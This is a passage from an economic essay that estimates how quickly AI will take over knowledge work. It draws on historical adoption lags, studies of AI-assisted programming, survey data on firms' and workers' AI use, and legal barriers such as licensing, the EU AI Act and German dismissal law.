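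To gain more, the wholesaler has to change the other 60 percent. It could let the agent approve small bills, pay suppliers daily instead of weekly, and ask them all to send invoices in the same format. These changes involve managers, the bank and hundreds of suppliers, so they take much longer than installing the software.

### Electric motors in old factories

Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within a few years. Yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). Their share passed 50 percent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

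In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the same shafts. This arrangement, called group drive, let them keep their buildings and leave their machines in place, but it limited what they could gain.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, in a single-storey building, so that materials moved through faster. They could also change one department without shutting down the whole plant. But switching to unit drive usually required a new factory, and replacing an old one that still worked was unprofitable. Many firms made the change only during the investment boom of the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output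 relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

Factors other than reorganisation also contributed to the delay and the later surge. David and Wright point out that electricity became much cheaper after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended at around the same time, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. The higher wages gave employers a new reason to save labour when they also had a better way to do it.

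### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 or replace its last manual exchange until 1978. The economist Michael Webb uses this case in 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes* to show that full adoption can take 90 years even when one company controls almost everything.

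Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives to find out why the company took so long to automate connecting calls. Besides connecting calls, operators helped callers who didn't know a number, timed the calls and wrote the tickets for billing. AT&T had to find another way to do each of these things.

AT&T also had to change the telephone system around the operators. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, which they couldn't do on a dial that had only digits. AT&T added letters to the dial so that callers could enter the start of the exchange's name. Customers needed new handsets, numbers and directories, and AT&T used newspapers, radio and cinemas to teach them to dial. Local managers doubted that the equipment was reliable or would save money. Each exchange had to be rewired,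 and some needed new buildings. Exchanges also had to hire maintenance workers, and temporary operators for the months before the change.

After AT&T had solved these problems, cost still delayed automation in small towns. Automation was worth the most in cities, where manual exchanges became very hard to run because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers. With 45,000 subscribers, there are more than a billion. A rural exchange might have only one operator to replace, but the equipment was still expensive. Similar economics may apply to AI. In *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), Neil Thompson of MIT argues that the fixed costs of putting AI to use favour larger firms.

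Webb's 90 years overstates the deployment lag, though, because the technology wasn't good enough for about the first 30. AT&T's early trials failed, and automatic switching took until about 1917 to match operators for speed and accuracy. That year AT&T began advising its local companies to adopt it in large cities, expecting to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. Dial service covered 32 percent of the network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, so it passed half in the mid-1930s, about 20 years after 1917.

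Employment didn't start falling as soon as automation began, either. The telephone industry had about 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than AT&T could automate it. These figures, from Feigenbaum and Gross, imply that the number of operators peaked later than 1920, the date Webb gave 80,000 Hours.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

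The personal computer went on sale to a mass market in 1981. American firms' spending on information technology rose through the 1980s, but productivity growth didn't clearly pick up until the second half of the 1990s. Computers and software made up almost none of the country's capital stock in 1970 and still only about 2 percent in 1990, according to Webb. Their share rose to 8 percent by 2000.

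Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures. Its output falls by 10 percent while its wage bill stays the same, so it looks less productive, even though it is building something valuable. When the new procedures start to pay off, output rises without any recorded investment to explain it, and productivity growth looks better than it is. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after the letter J because measured productivity growth dips before it rises. They estimated that counting the unrecorded investment that accompanied computers and software would raise American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure.

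In July 2026, Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs used the computer era to estimate how long the benefits of AI might take to appear. Peng compared industries and found that investment in information and communications technology slightly reduced measured productivity growth for four years. The gains became statistically significant after eight years and peaked in year 12. Lichtenberg notes that if the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 is comparable to the launch of the personal computer in 1981, the gains from AI would become clear around 2030 and peak around 2034.

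At the peak of the effect, each percentage-point rise in the technology's share of the capital stock added about 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth, according to Zhao Ying's *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”*, a more detailed account of Peng's research. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of other investment, about two-thirds of it in software and databases and the rest in reorganising work. Firms didn't greatly increase their spending on reorganisation until the mid-1990s.

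Firms seem to be neglecting reorganisation again. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies that firms will spend about $280 billion on AI-related software, new procedures and the like in 2026. Semafor puts this year's likely spending on data centres and other AI infrastructure at $700 billion, so firms are spending about 40 cents on things like software and procedures for each dollar of hardware. The comparison with $1.70 is rough, because cloud companies are building data centres ahead of demand, but it suggests that much of the reorganisation hasn't happened yet.

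Peng's 8 to 12 years is only a rough guide for AI. The dates assume a 2022 start. Counting from late 2025, when agents became useful for many more tasks, would move them to about 2033 and 2037. Some of the delay in the computer era also came from expensive chips and from networks that were of little use until enough people had joined, and both problems may be smaller for AI. Productivity statistics also lag behind changes inside firms, so a company could hand over much of its office work to AI years before the gains showed up in national figures.

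Some economists already see productivity gains in the industries closest to the technology. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed out that output in information and communications industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth there (quoted in Ma, 2026). This is weak evidence for the rest of the economy, because these industries need to reorganise less than most to use AI.

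### How adoption speeds up and slows down

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few firms adopt them at first, then many do so in a short time, and the last ones take much longer. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share adopted = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *t₀* is the date when adoption reaches 50 percent, and *k* sets how fast the technology spreads. The curve is symmetrical, so going from 10 to 50 percent takes half as long as going from 10 to 90 percent. That is ten years if the full move takes 20, and five if it takes ten.

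On the curve, going from 1 to 10 percent adoption takes slightly longer than going from 10 to 50 percent. In the 20-year case, a technology takes 21 years to reach half if it starts at 1 percent, but ten years if it starts at 10 percent. The deployment lag for AI will therefore depend heavily on how much work AI is already doing on the capability date.

Factory electrification fits the curve fairly well. Its rise from about 5 percent in 1900 to 50 percent in 1919 implies that going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 28 years. Its further rise to nearly 80 percent by 1929 implies about 32 years. Webb gives a similar pace across the economy, where electricity and computers each took about 30 years to go from introduction to 50 percent adoption.

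Forecasters also have to decide what to count, because the share of firms that use AI can be high while the share of work it does is tiny. According to Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet*, Goldman Sachs found that median spending on AI was only $12 per employee per month in July 2026, up from $5 at the beginning of the year. Among the top tenth of corporate spenders it was $650. Only 11 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had quantified the productivity gains from a particular use of AI. Most firms therefore seem to be near the bottom of the curve when measured by spending, even if nearly all have bought some AI.

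### What happened when AI reached programmers

Programmers should have been able to adopt AI quickly. Their work is already digital, they can test much of it automatically, and many of them like new tools. The company that He and colleagues studied also made adoption easier by paying for commercial AI tools, not limiting how much its developers could use them, and encouraging them to experiment.

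In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told the engineering staff to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) accepted per engineer per month. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

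Developers didn't seem to be gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase, though. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14 to 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods miss gains that build up with use, but the company didn't assign AI to developers at random, so the true effect remains uncertain.

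The extra code soon created more work for reviewers. The company received 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. By the end, AI reviewed 84 percent of pull requests, up from about 19 percent.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. That is encouraging, but this measure would miss code that works today and will be hard to maintain in three years. The study also didn't measure how much the additional code was worth to customers.

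Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further towards the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier. The gains were much smaller at the later stages of the work:

| What they counted | Multiple of the level before AI |
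|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the 180 percent includes work by autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Excluding the agents' work, coding activity rose by about 140 percent. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to.

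Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by AI's output being a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code can't make up for a shortage of human effort at all. In a simplified one-stage version of their model that weights code and human effort equally, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent. Larger gains require people to review and release software faster, or AI to take over more of that work.

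New apps have appeared faster since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data end in December 2025 and leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

The two studies suggest different reasons for the slow start. He and colleagues found that developers' output kept rising as they used AI more, from about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months to 2 times after nine. That suggests people need practice, but better models also came out during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its launch. These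 early adopters' gains levelled off, then rose sharply when a much better model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, which suggests that practice mattered less than the model. If so, some of the apparent deployment lag in programming was a wait for more capable AI, and occupations that start with better models could skip that part of the delay. Firms would still have to decide how much of the AI's work a person needs to check.

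## Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, but firms may adapt to AI faster. They would need to reorganise little for an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does, and the AI could do much of the installation itself. New firms could also build their procedures around AI from the start. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI companies' revenue jumped within months of the release of better agents, while the share of firms that use AI rose slowly and steadily.

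### Patel's objection

Many people explain the limited use of AI by saying that any technology takes time to spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called this "cope", an excuse for what the models still can't do.

Patel argues that companies hire people all the time without redesigning themselves, even though an employer can't easily tell a good applicant from a bad one and a bad hire is expensive. A company that had found one good AI worker could run more copies of it. Each copy could read the company's files and messages in minutes and share what it learned with the others. He borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, so an AI with the same abilities should too.

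In Patel's view, the models lacked the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and it isn't worth training a separate model for each small task in each laboratory, whereas a person can learn these tasks on the job.

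Low use of AI today doesn't show whether the main obstacle is that models aren't capable enough or that firms are slow to reorganise, because either would keep use low. But if ability is the main obstacle, use should jump within months of a model becoming good enough, and similar firms should adopt it at about the same time. If the main obstacle is reorganisation, a better model should make little difference at first, and similar firms should vary widely in how much they use it.

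Part of the disagreement is only about whether to attribute a failure to the AI's limited ability or to the firm's not having reorganised. Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent pays both December bills from a supplier that always bills twice, a mistake the clerk has learned to avoid. Patel would say that the agent can't learn the job as the clerk did. Someone who expects a long lag would say that the wholesaler hasn't written down what its clerk knows. A forecaster who requires AI to learn on the job will therefore give a later capability date, and should expect a shorter deployment lag after it. Adding a long lag based on earlier technologies to that later date would count some of the delay twice.

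Patel expected AI to take perhaps another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. He now expects AI to be able to do the work much sooner, but his argument about what happens after that still holds.

### Whether AI can install itself

Computers spread slowly partly because firms needed IT departments, security experts and specialist software. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that a capable enough AI could do all of this work itself. A company could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. The AI could also plan the human staff's training.

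At the wholesaler, an agent could write the code to connect to the ledger, merge the three names for the same supplier and draft instructions for disputed bills. It could also shorten the trial period. Instead of waiting 60 working days for 3,000 new invoices, the wholesaler could test the agent in hours on the 3,000 it already has from the past three months, with the clerk's entries attached. A cautious firm would still want a live trial, though probably a shorter one, because old invoices contain the clerk's mistakes and won't show how the agent handles a new kind of fraud.

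An AI agent can't grant itself access to a company's bank account or decide who pays for its errors. Suppose adoption takes two years, and decisions like these take up a quarter of that time. Even if the agent did everything else instantly, adoption would take six months. That would be four times as fast as the original two years, a large change from earlier technologies.

In 2025, AI companies were still sending people to install AI for customers. OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" worked with the farm-machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. This example predates the agents of late 2025, so it is weak evidence about what AI will be able to install in 2028.

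Alexander doesn't expect self-installation to remove the delay. The personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, so Alexander's median estimate for the diffusion gap is ten years, with a 25 percent chance that it is less than three. Regulation accounts for most of the chance of a longer delay.

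### New firms built around AI

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, has argued that AI which improves itself won't necessarily spread at a compounding rate, because institutions are slow to change. The blog Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses this argument. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of how new firms drive out old ones that fail to adapt. If that happens with AI, its spread will depend less on how quickly old firms reorganise.

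The new firm could be a bookkeeping company rather than another wholesaler. If it ran mostly on agents, it could offer to do the wholesaler's accounts for half of what the clerk costs. The wholesaler would have to hand over its records and answer questions, but it wouldn't have to build or supervise anything.

Winning customers still takes time. If AI-first firms had 1 percent of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would need almost six years to reach half. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of predictions about American work, also expects new firms to need several years to displace old ones. They point out that jobs in photographic processing took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though the technology was almost obsolete.

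Some investors are trying to save that time by buying firms that already have customers, such as accountancy or dental practices, and rebuilding them around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, 2026) think it is too early to tell whether these "AI rollups" will succeed.

Some evidence suggests that young firms adopt AI sooner. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. But they counted any firm that used AI, however little, so their result doesn't show how much business AI-first firms have won.

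### How widely firms and workers use AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any function in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) tracks the results over time, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by firm size, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares them with payments by customers of Ramp, a platform that companies use to manage spending. For workers, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a national survey of people aged 18 to 64, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partners.

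| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45.2% | Nordqvist |
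| US employees who use AI at least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% | Chalfant |
| US workers who use AI daily | May 2026 | 15% | Metaculus |
| US working hours in which people use generative AI | May 2026 | 6.3% | Nordqvist |

Some of the widest differences between adoption estimates come from how surveys weight firms. At the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put adoption at about 78 percent, while the Census figure was 18 percent. Brown (2026) explains in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that the Atlanta survey weights firms by number of employees, so a bank with 40,000 staff counts for far more than a landscaping company with ten. The Census survey counts the two firms equally.

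Hours spent using AI are the most useful of these measures for judging the effect on jobs, and they are still low. If users work average hours, the typical user spends about 14 percent of the working week using AI, or five and a half hours out of 40. Nordqvist also reports an estimate that AI saves 2.2 percent of all working hours, or about 21 minutes for each hour of use. Senior executives average only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten of them told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

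Most firms that use AI also confine it to a small part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the Census survey, found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate. This resembles the early years of electrification, when factories had bought motors but not yet rearranged their machines.

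Firms are nevertheless adopting AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. In the Census survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If adoption follows a logistic curve at that pace, it would go from 10 to 90 percent in about nine years, compared with roughly 30 for factory electrification. Half of all firms would be using AI by the end of 2028. The comparison overstates how much faster AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user if one employee asks a chatbot for help, while the electrification figures measure the share of power that electric motors supplied.

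The same curve gives a rough date for when people will use AI for half of their working hours. The share of workers who use AI rose from 40.7 to 45.2 percent in the six months to May 2026, a slower pace along the curve than that of firms. If the share of working hours spent using AI grew at either the workers' or the firms' rate, it would reach half between late 2031 and late 2033. That is different from AI doing half of the work, since a person who uses AI for an hour is still working for that hour. Hours of use will also become a less informative measure as agents improve, because an agent that reconciles accounts overnight takes none of the clerk's time.

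### Revenue compared with pay

Patel proposed judging AI's ability by AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so employers should be willing to spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. In December 2025, he estimated that the companies' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of that.

The gap has since shrunk quickly. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, after growing nearly eightfold in five and a half months, a rate equivalent to 85-fold in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI were on track to pass $200 billion a year by December, which is about 1 percent of Erdil's $20 trillion estimate of remote workers' pay. Patel had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, so revenue is about four years ahead of his forecast.

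However, the comparison with pay is a poor guide to how much work AI does, because AI is cheap. If AI costs 3 percent of a human wage, as Redwood Research puts it, then doing all remote work would bring in only $600 billion a year, not the trillions that Patel expects. At that price, $200 billion would pay for a third of all remote work, which is clearly more than AI does. Much of the money is probably spent on private use, failed attempts and work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

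The speed at which sales increased is more informative than their level. Sales began rising quickly just after Claude Opus 4.5 made agents useful for long programming tasks, as one would expect if the limited ability of earlier models had kept customers from buying.

### The gap between possible and actual use

Anthropic's Economic Index uses records of what people do with Claude to measure observed use of AI for individual tasks, rather than exposure, which covers the tasks AI could do. Tasks that AI could do but that rarely appear in the records are part of the gap between exposure and observed use.

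Such a gap is hard to interpret. A task may be missing because firms haven't reorganised, because Claude does it badly despite a favourable rating, or because people use another company's model for it. The size of the gap also depends on the standard for what AI can do. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño rated 51.9 percent of American work as at least partly delegable to an agent, about eight times the 6.3 percent of working hours in which people use generative AI. This suggests that firms aren't using most of what it can do.

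But the same researchers rated only 3.7 percent of work in high-income countries as fully delegable. By that standard, AI has hardly any unused ability, as Patel argues. The percentages measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how people can see either a long lag or none in similar data. The first rating is more relevant to an employer who wants help with a task, and the second to one who wants to replace the employee.

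### Adoption at the speed of people

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and argues that better models won't remove the main obstacles to adoption. Narayanan told Tim O'Reilly that the pace of adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, and that this follows a different logic from technical progress.

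The theory has four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use the product, and finally organisations, laws and professional norms adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and the last is the least predictable because it often needs many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

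AI as Normal Technology also warns against assuming that people who have access to AI use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day.

That last example also shows how quickly a human obstacle can disappear. People's habits limited their use of the thinking models only while they had to choose a model themselves. When GPT-5 began choosing automatically, use of those models rose sharply. An agent that installs itself would similarly remove some of the work that now slows adoption by firms.

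Narayanan and Kapoor developed their case in June 2026 with a study of programming, where AI is most advanced and few regulations limit its use. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering software that the team can take responsibility for. AI has greatly shortened the building. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, so even instant coding would leave much of the job unchanged. Deciding and delivering need people who understand the software and the business, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to remain true of most knowledge work.

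The argument for keeping people in charge of delivery rests partly on the unreliability of today's models, which could disappear as AI becomes more capable. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if AI became reliable, societies could choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. They still expect AI to do a great deal. According to Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan said in July 2026 that AI would end up doing any task that someone can specify precisely, leaving people with work that nobody has yet defined.

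They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is therefore some evidence against it, although faster research doesn't by itself change how a wholesaler pays its bills.

### Telling the explanations apart

The arrival of useful agents in late 2025 was a natural test, because AI improved suddenly while firms stayed much the same. Revenue jumped within months, but growth in the share of firms using AI picked up only somewhat. In Kent Applied's figures, that share rose by 2.5 percentage points from mid-November to early April and by 4.8 points in the following six months. Even among Ramp's customers, adoption has risen steadily since its initial jump after ChatGPT's launch, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

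Firms also predicted their own adoption fairly well. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the end of June, 21.7 percent were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between expected and actual use in the first half of 2025. If better models could quickly lead firms that had never used AI to adopt it, actual use should have exceeded these forecasts.

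So most of the new revenue probably came from people and firms that already used AI, especially programmers. Patel seems to be right that AI's ability was the limit for them. Demirer and colleagues saw the same pattern in early users of Claude Code, whose output rose sharply when a better model came out.

Patel's argument is harder to reconcile with the number of firms that don't use AI. Firms can all buy the same models, yet *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in even one function in the winter of 2025–26. Such firms have plenty of writing, programming and analysis that AI could already speed up. Some respondents may not have known what their colleagues were using, but that is unlikely to explain why nearly half of the firms reported no use.

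None of this tests Patel's central claim, which is about an AI that could take over an employee's whole job. No company sells one yet. Working with such an AI might be like working with a capable colleague, and so take less learning than using a new tool. The best test would be an occupation in which AI had begun to meet an employee's standard. If firms handed over most of that work within a year or two, electric motors and telephone exchanges would be poor guides to how fast AI spreads. If most well-run firms still gave AI only a small part of the work after four years, a lack of ability couldn't be the main obstacle.

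Epoch AI handed part of its chart-making to an AI model once one was good enough, but an organisation that studies AI probably adopts it about as quickly as any employer could.

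## How much can law and regulation slow the replacement of workers?

Existing law protects roughly a third of computer-facing jobs in the United States, but mostly by requiring a person to approve the work, which takes far fewer people than doing it. Even if these rules kept AI out of the protected jobs completely, they would probably delay the date when AI does half of all knowledge work by two to nine years, depending on how fast AI spreads elsewhere. A longer delay would probably require new laws, or a decision by AI companies or governments to keep the strongest models off the market.

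### How many jobs the law protects

No official statistics classify jobs by the legal barriers to automating them, but licensing figures allow a rough estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* covers 63 million people in seven mostly desk-based groups: management, business and finance, computing, engineering, law, the arts and media, and office support. That is close to the 61 million jobs that people could do from home. About 15 percent of the people in these groups hold a government licence, and the share ranges from 6.4 percent in computing to 59.8 percent in law.

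Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) figures on public employees imply that about 11 percent of workers without a licence work for government. If the same is true of desk-based workers, procurement rules cover another 9 percent of the total.

Nobody counts the jobs in which a named person must be held responsible for errors. One guess is to count everyone else in business and finance. That is generous, because it includes not only loan officers and recruiters but also market analysts, whose mistakes rarely have legal consequences.

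| Legal barrier | Examples | Rough share of desk-based jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only licensed people may do or sign the work | Lawyers, auditors | 15% |
| Public procurement rules | Benefits and tax officials | 9% |
| A named person must answer for errors | Loan officers, recruiters | 12% |
| None of these | Accounts clerks, programmers | 64% |

The licensed share is probably too high, because some people hold a licence that their job doesn't require, such as a manager who used to teach. But licences are more common in knowledge work as a whole, where about 26 percent of people in professional, managerial and office jobs, including nurses and schoolteachers, hold one. The share also varies by country. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) found that licensing covers about 14 percent of workers in Denmark and more than 40 percent in India and South Africa.

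*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, a 2026 study, ranks 923 occupations by both what AI can do and how risky it would be to hand the work to AI. It finds that risk greatly reduces the number of occupations that employers could realistically automate. But the occupations that remain most exposed are those whose work is entirely digital.

### What a licence protects

In California, practising law without an active State Bar licence is a misdemeanour, and other states have similar rules. AI agents can't hold a licence, so a company that sold their legal advice directly to the public could be breaking the law.

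A licensed lawyer can still use AI, and the effect on legal jobs depends on how much time the lawyer spends on each case. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats licensing in law, medicine and accounting as an extra cost of replacing people. Suppose a contract review takes a lawyer ten hours at $200 an hour, or $2,000, and AI can do it for 3 percent of that, or $60. If a lawyer must spend two hours checking the result, the cost rises to $460. The firm still saves 77 percent and needs 80 percent less of the lawyer's time.

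Clients can also avoid the barrier. The wholesaler doesn't need a licence to draft its own contract with a supplier, so it can use an AI instead of a lawyer.

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that AI already helps produce diagnoses, contract reviews and audits, but licensing rules don't define what a professional's signature on this work means. It proposes making licence holders strictly liable for AI work they sign, so they would have to pay for errors even if they had been careful. Such a rule would probably preserve more jobs than today's licences do, because professionals would have a strong reason to check everything.

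How much checking AI needs depends on how often it is wrong. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites an evaluation in which two specialised legal research tools gave false information in 17 and 33 percent of cases. The evaluation dates from 2025 or earlier, so current tools may be much better. The paper also cites evidence that people are poor at catching AI's mistakes. Inexperienced readers of mammograms rated 79.7 percent of them correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. A duty to review AI's work can therefore keep someone employed without preventing many errors.

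The requirement for a licensed person could easily last more than ten years. The licensed share of American workers rose from about 5 percent in the 1950s to about 22 percent in 2016 and has stayed there since, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis research summarised in CLEAR's *New research shows fewer new professions being licensed*. States almost never repeal a licence requirement. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who wrote a book on licensing, argues in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that licensing boards are slow to adapt to technology.

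States can also extend the protection. In August 2025, Illinois banned using AI to provide therapy but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative work.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that campaigns for less regulation, argues that licences also make it harder for workers who lose jobs elsewhere to move into growing occupations. An accounts clerk who loses a job to AI, for example, can't quickly qualify as a nurse or a teacher.

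### Human oversight and public procurement

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" AI, but it doesn't reserve any occupation for people. The high-risk category covers many uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight among the duties. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, for instance, will have to assign a competent person to oversee it. But one person could oversee the ranking for many vacancies, so the employer may need fewer recruiters.

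These duties were due to start in August 2026. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would depend on weren't ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.
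- **2 August 2030** for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using when the duties began.

Outside the public sector, systems already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to introduce AI before then, so the law could briefly speed up adoption. But the exemption may not last long, because AI companies change their models often.

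Public bodies also buy slowly. An American agency usually has to publish its requirements, compare bids and justify its choice. If a losing bidder objects, the Government Accountability Office has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency normally has to wait for the decision. A better model may come out before the agency has signed a contract for the old one. However, an agency can get AI much faster if a supplier adds it to software the agency already uses.

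### Dismissing staff in Germany

Employment law can protect people in occupations that need no licence. If the wholesaler were in Germany and had more than ten employees, it could dismiss an established clerk only for a legally accepted reason. Automation can qualify as one such reason, "urgent operational requirements", because German courts rarely question an employer's decision to reorganise. The wholesaler would still have to check whether it had a suitable vacancy for the clerk. If several clerks did similar work, it would have to consider their age, length of service, family obligations and disabilities when choosing whom to dismiss.

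Many German firms also have a works council elected by the staff. A dismissal is void if the employer hasn't consulted the council first. In companies with more than 20 employees, management must negotiate with the council before introducing fundamentally new working methods, though the council can't veto them.

These rules make dismissal slower and more expensive. A clerk with 20 years' service is entitled to seven months' notice. One formula in German law sets severance pay at half a month's wages for each year of service, or ten months' wages for this clerk. If AI costs 3 percent of the clerk's wage, the wholesaler would recover the severance pay in less than a year. Including time for negotiations, German law might keep the clerk employed for another year or two.

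The wholesaler could start using AI during that time, so the law would delay job losses more than the use of AI. American workers have much less protection. Federal law generally requires only 60 days' notice, and only for large layoffs at employers with at least 100 staff.

### What the new Congress may do

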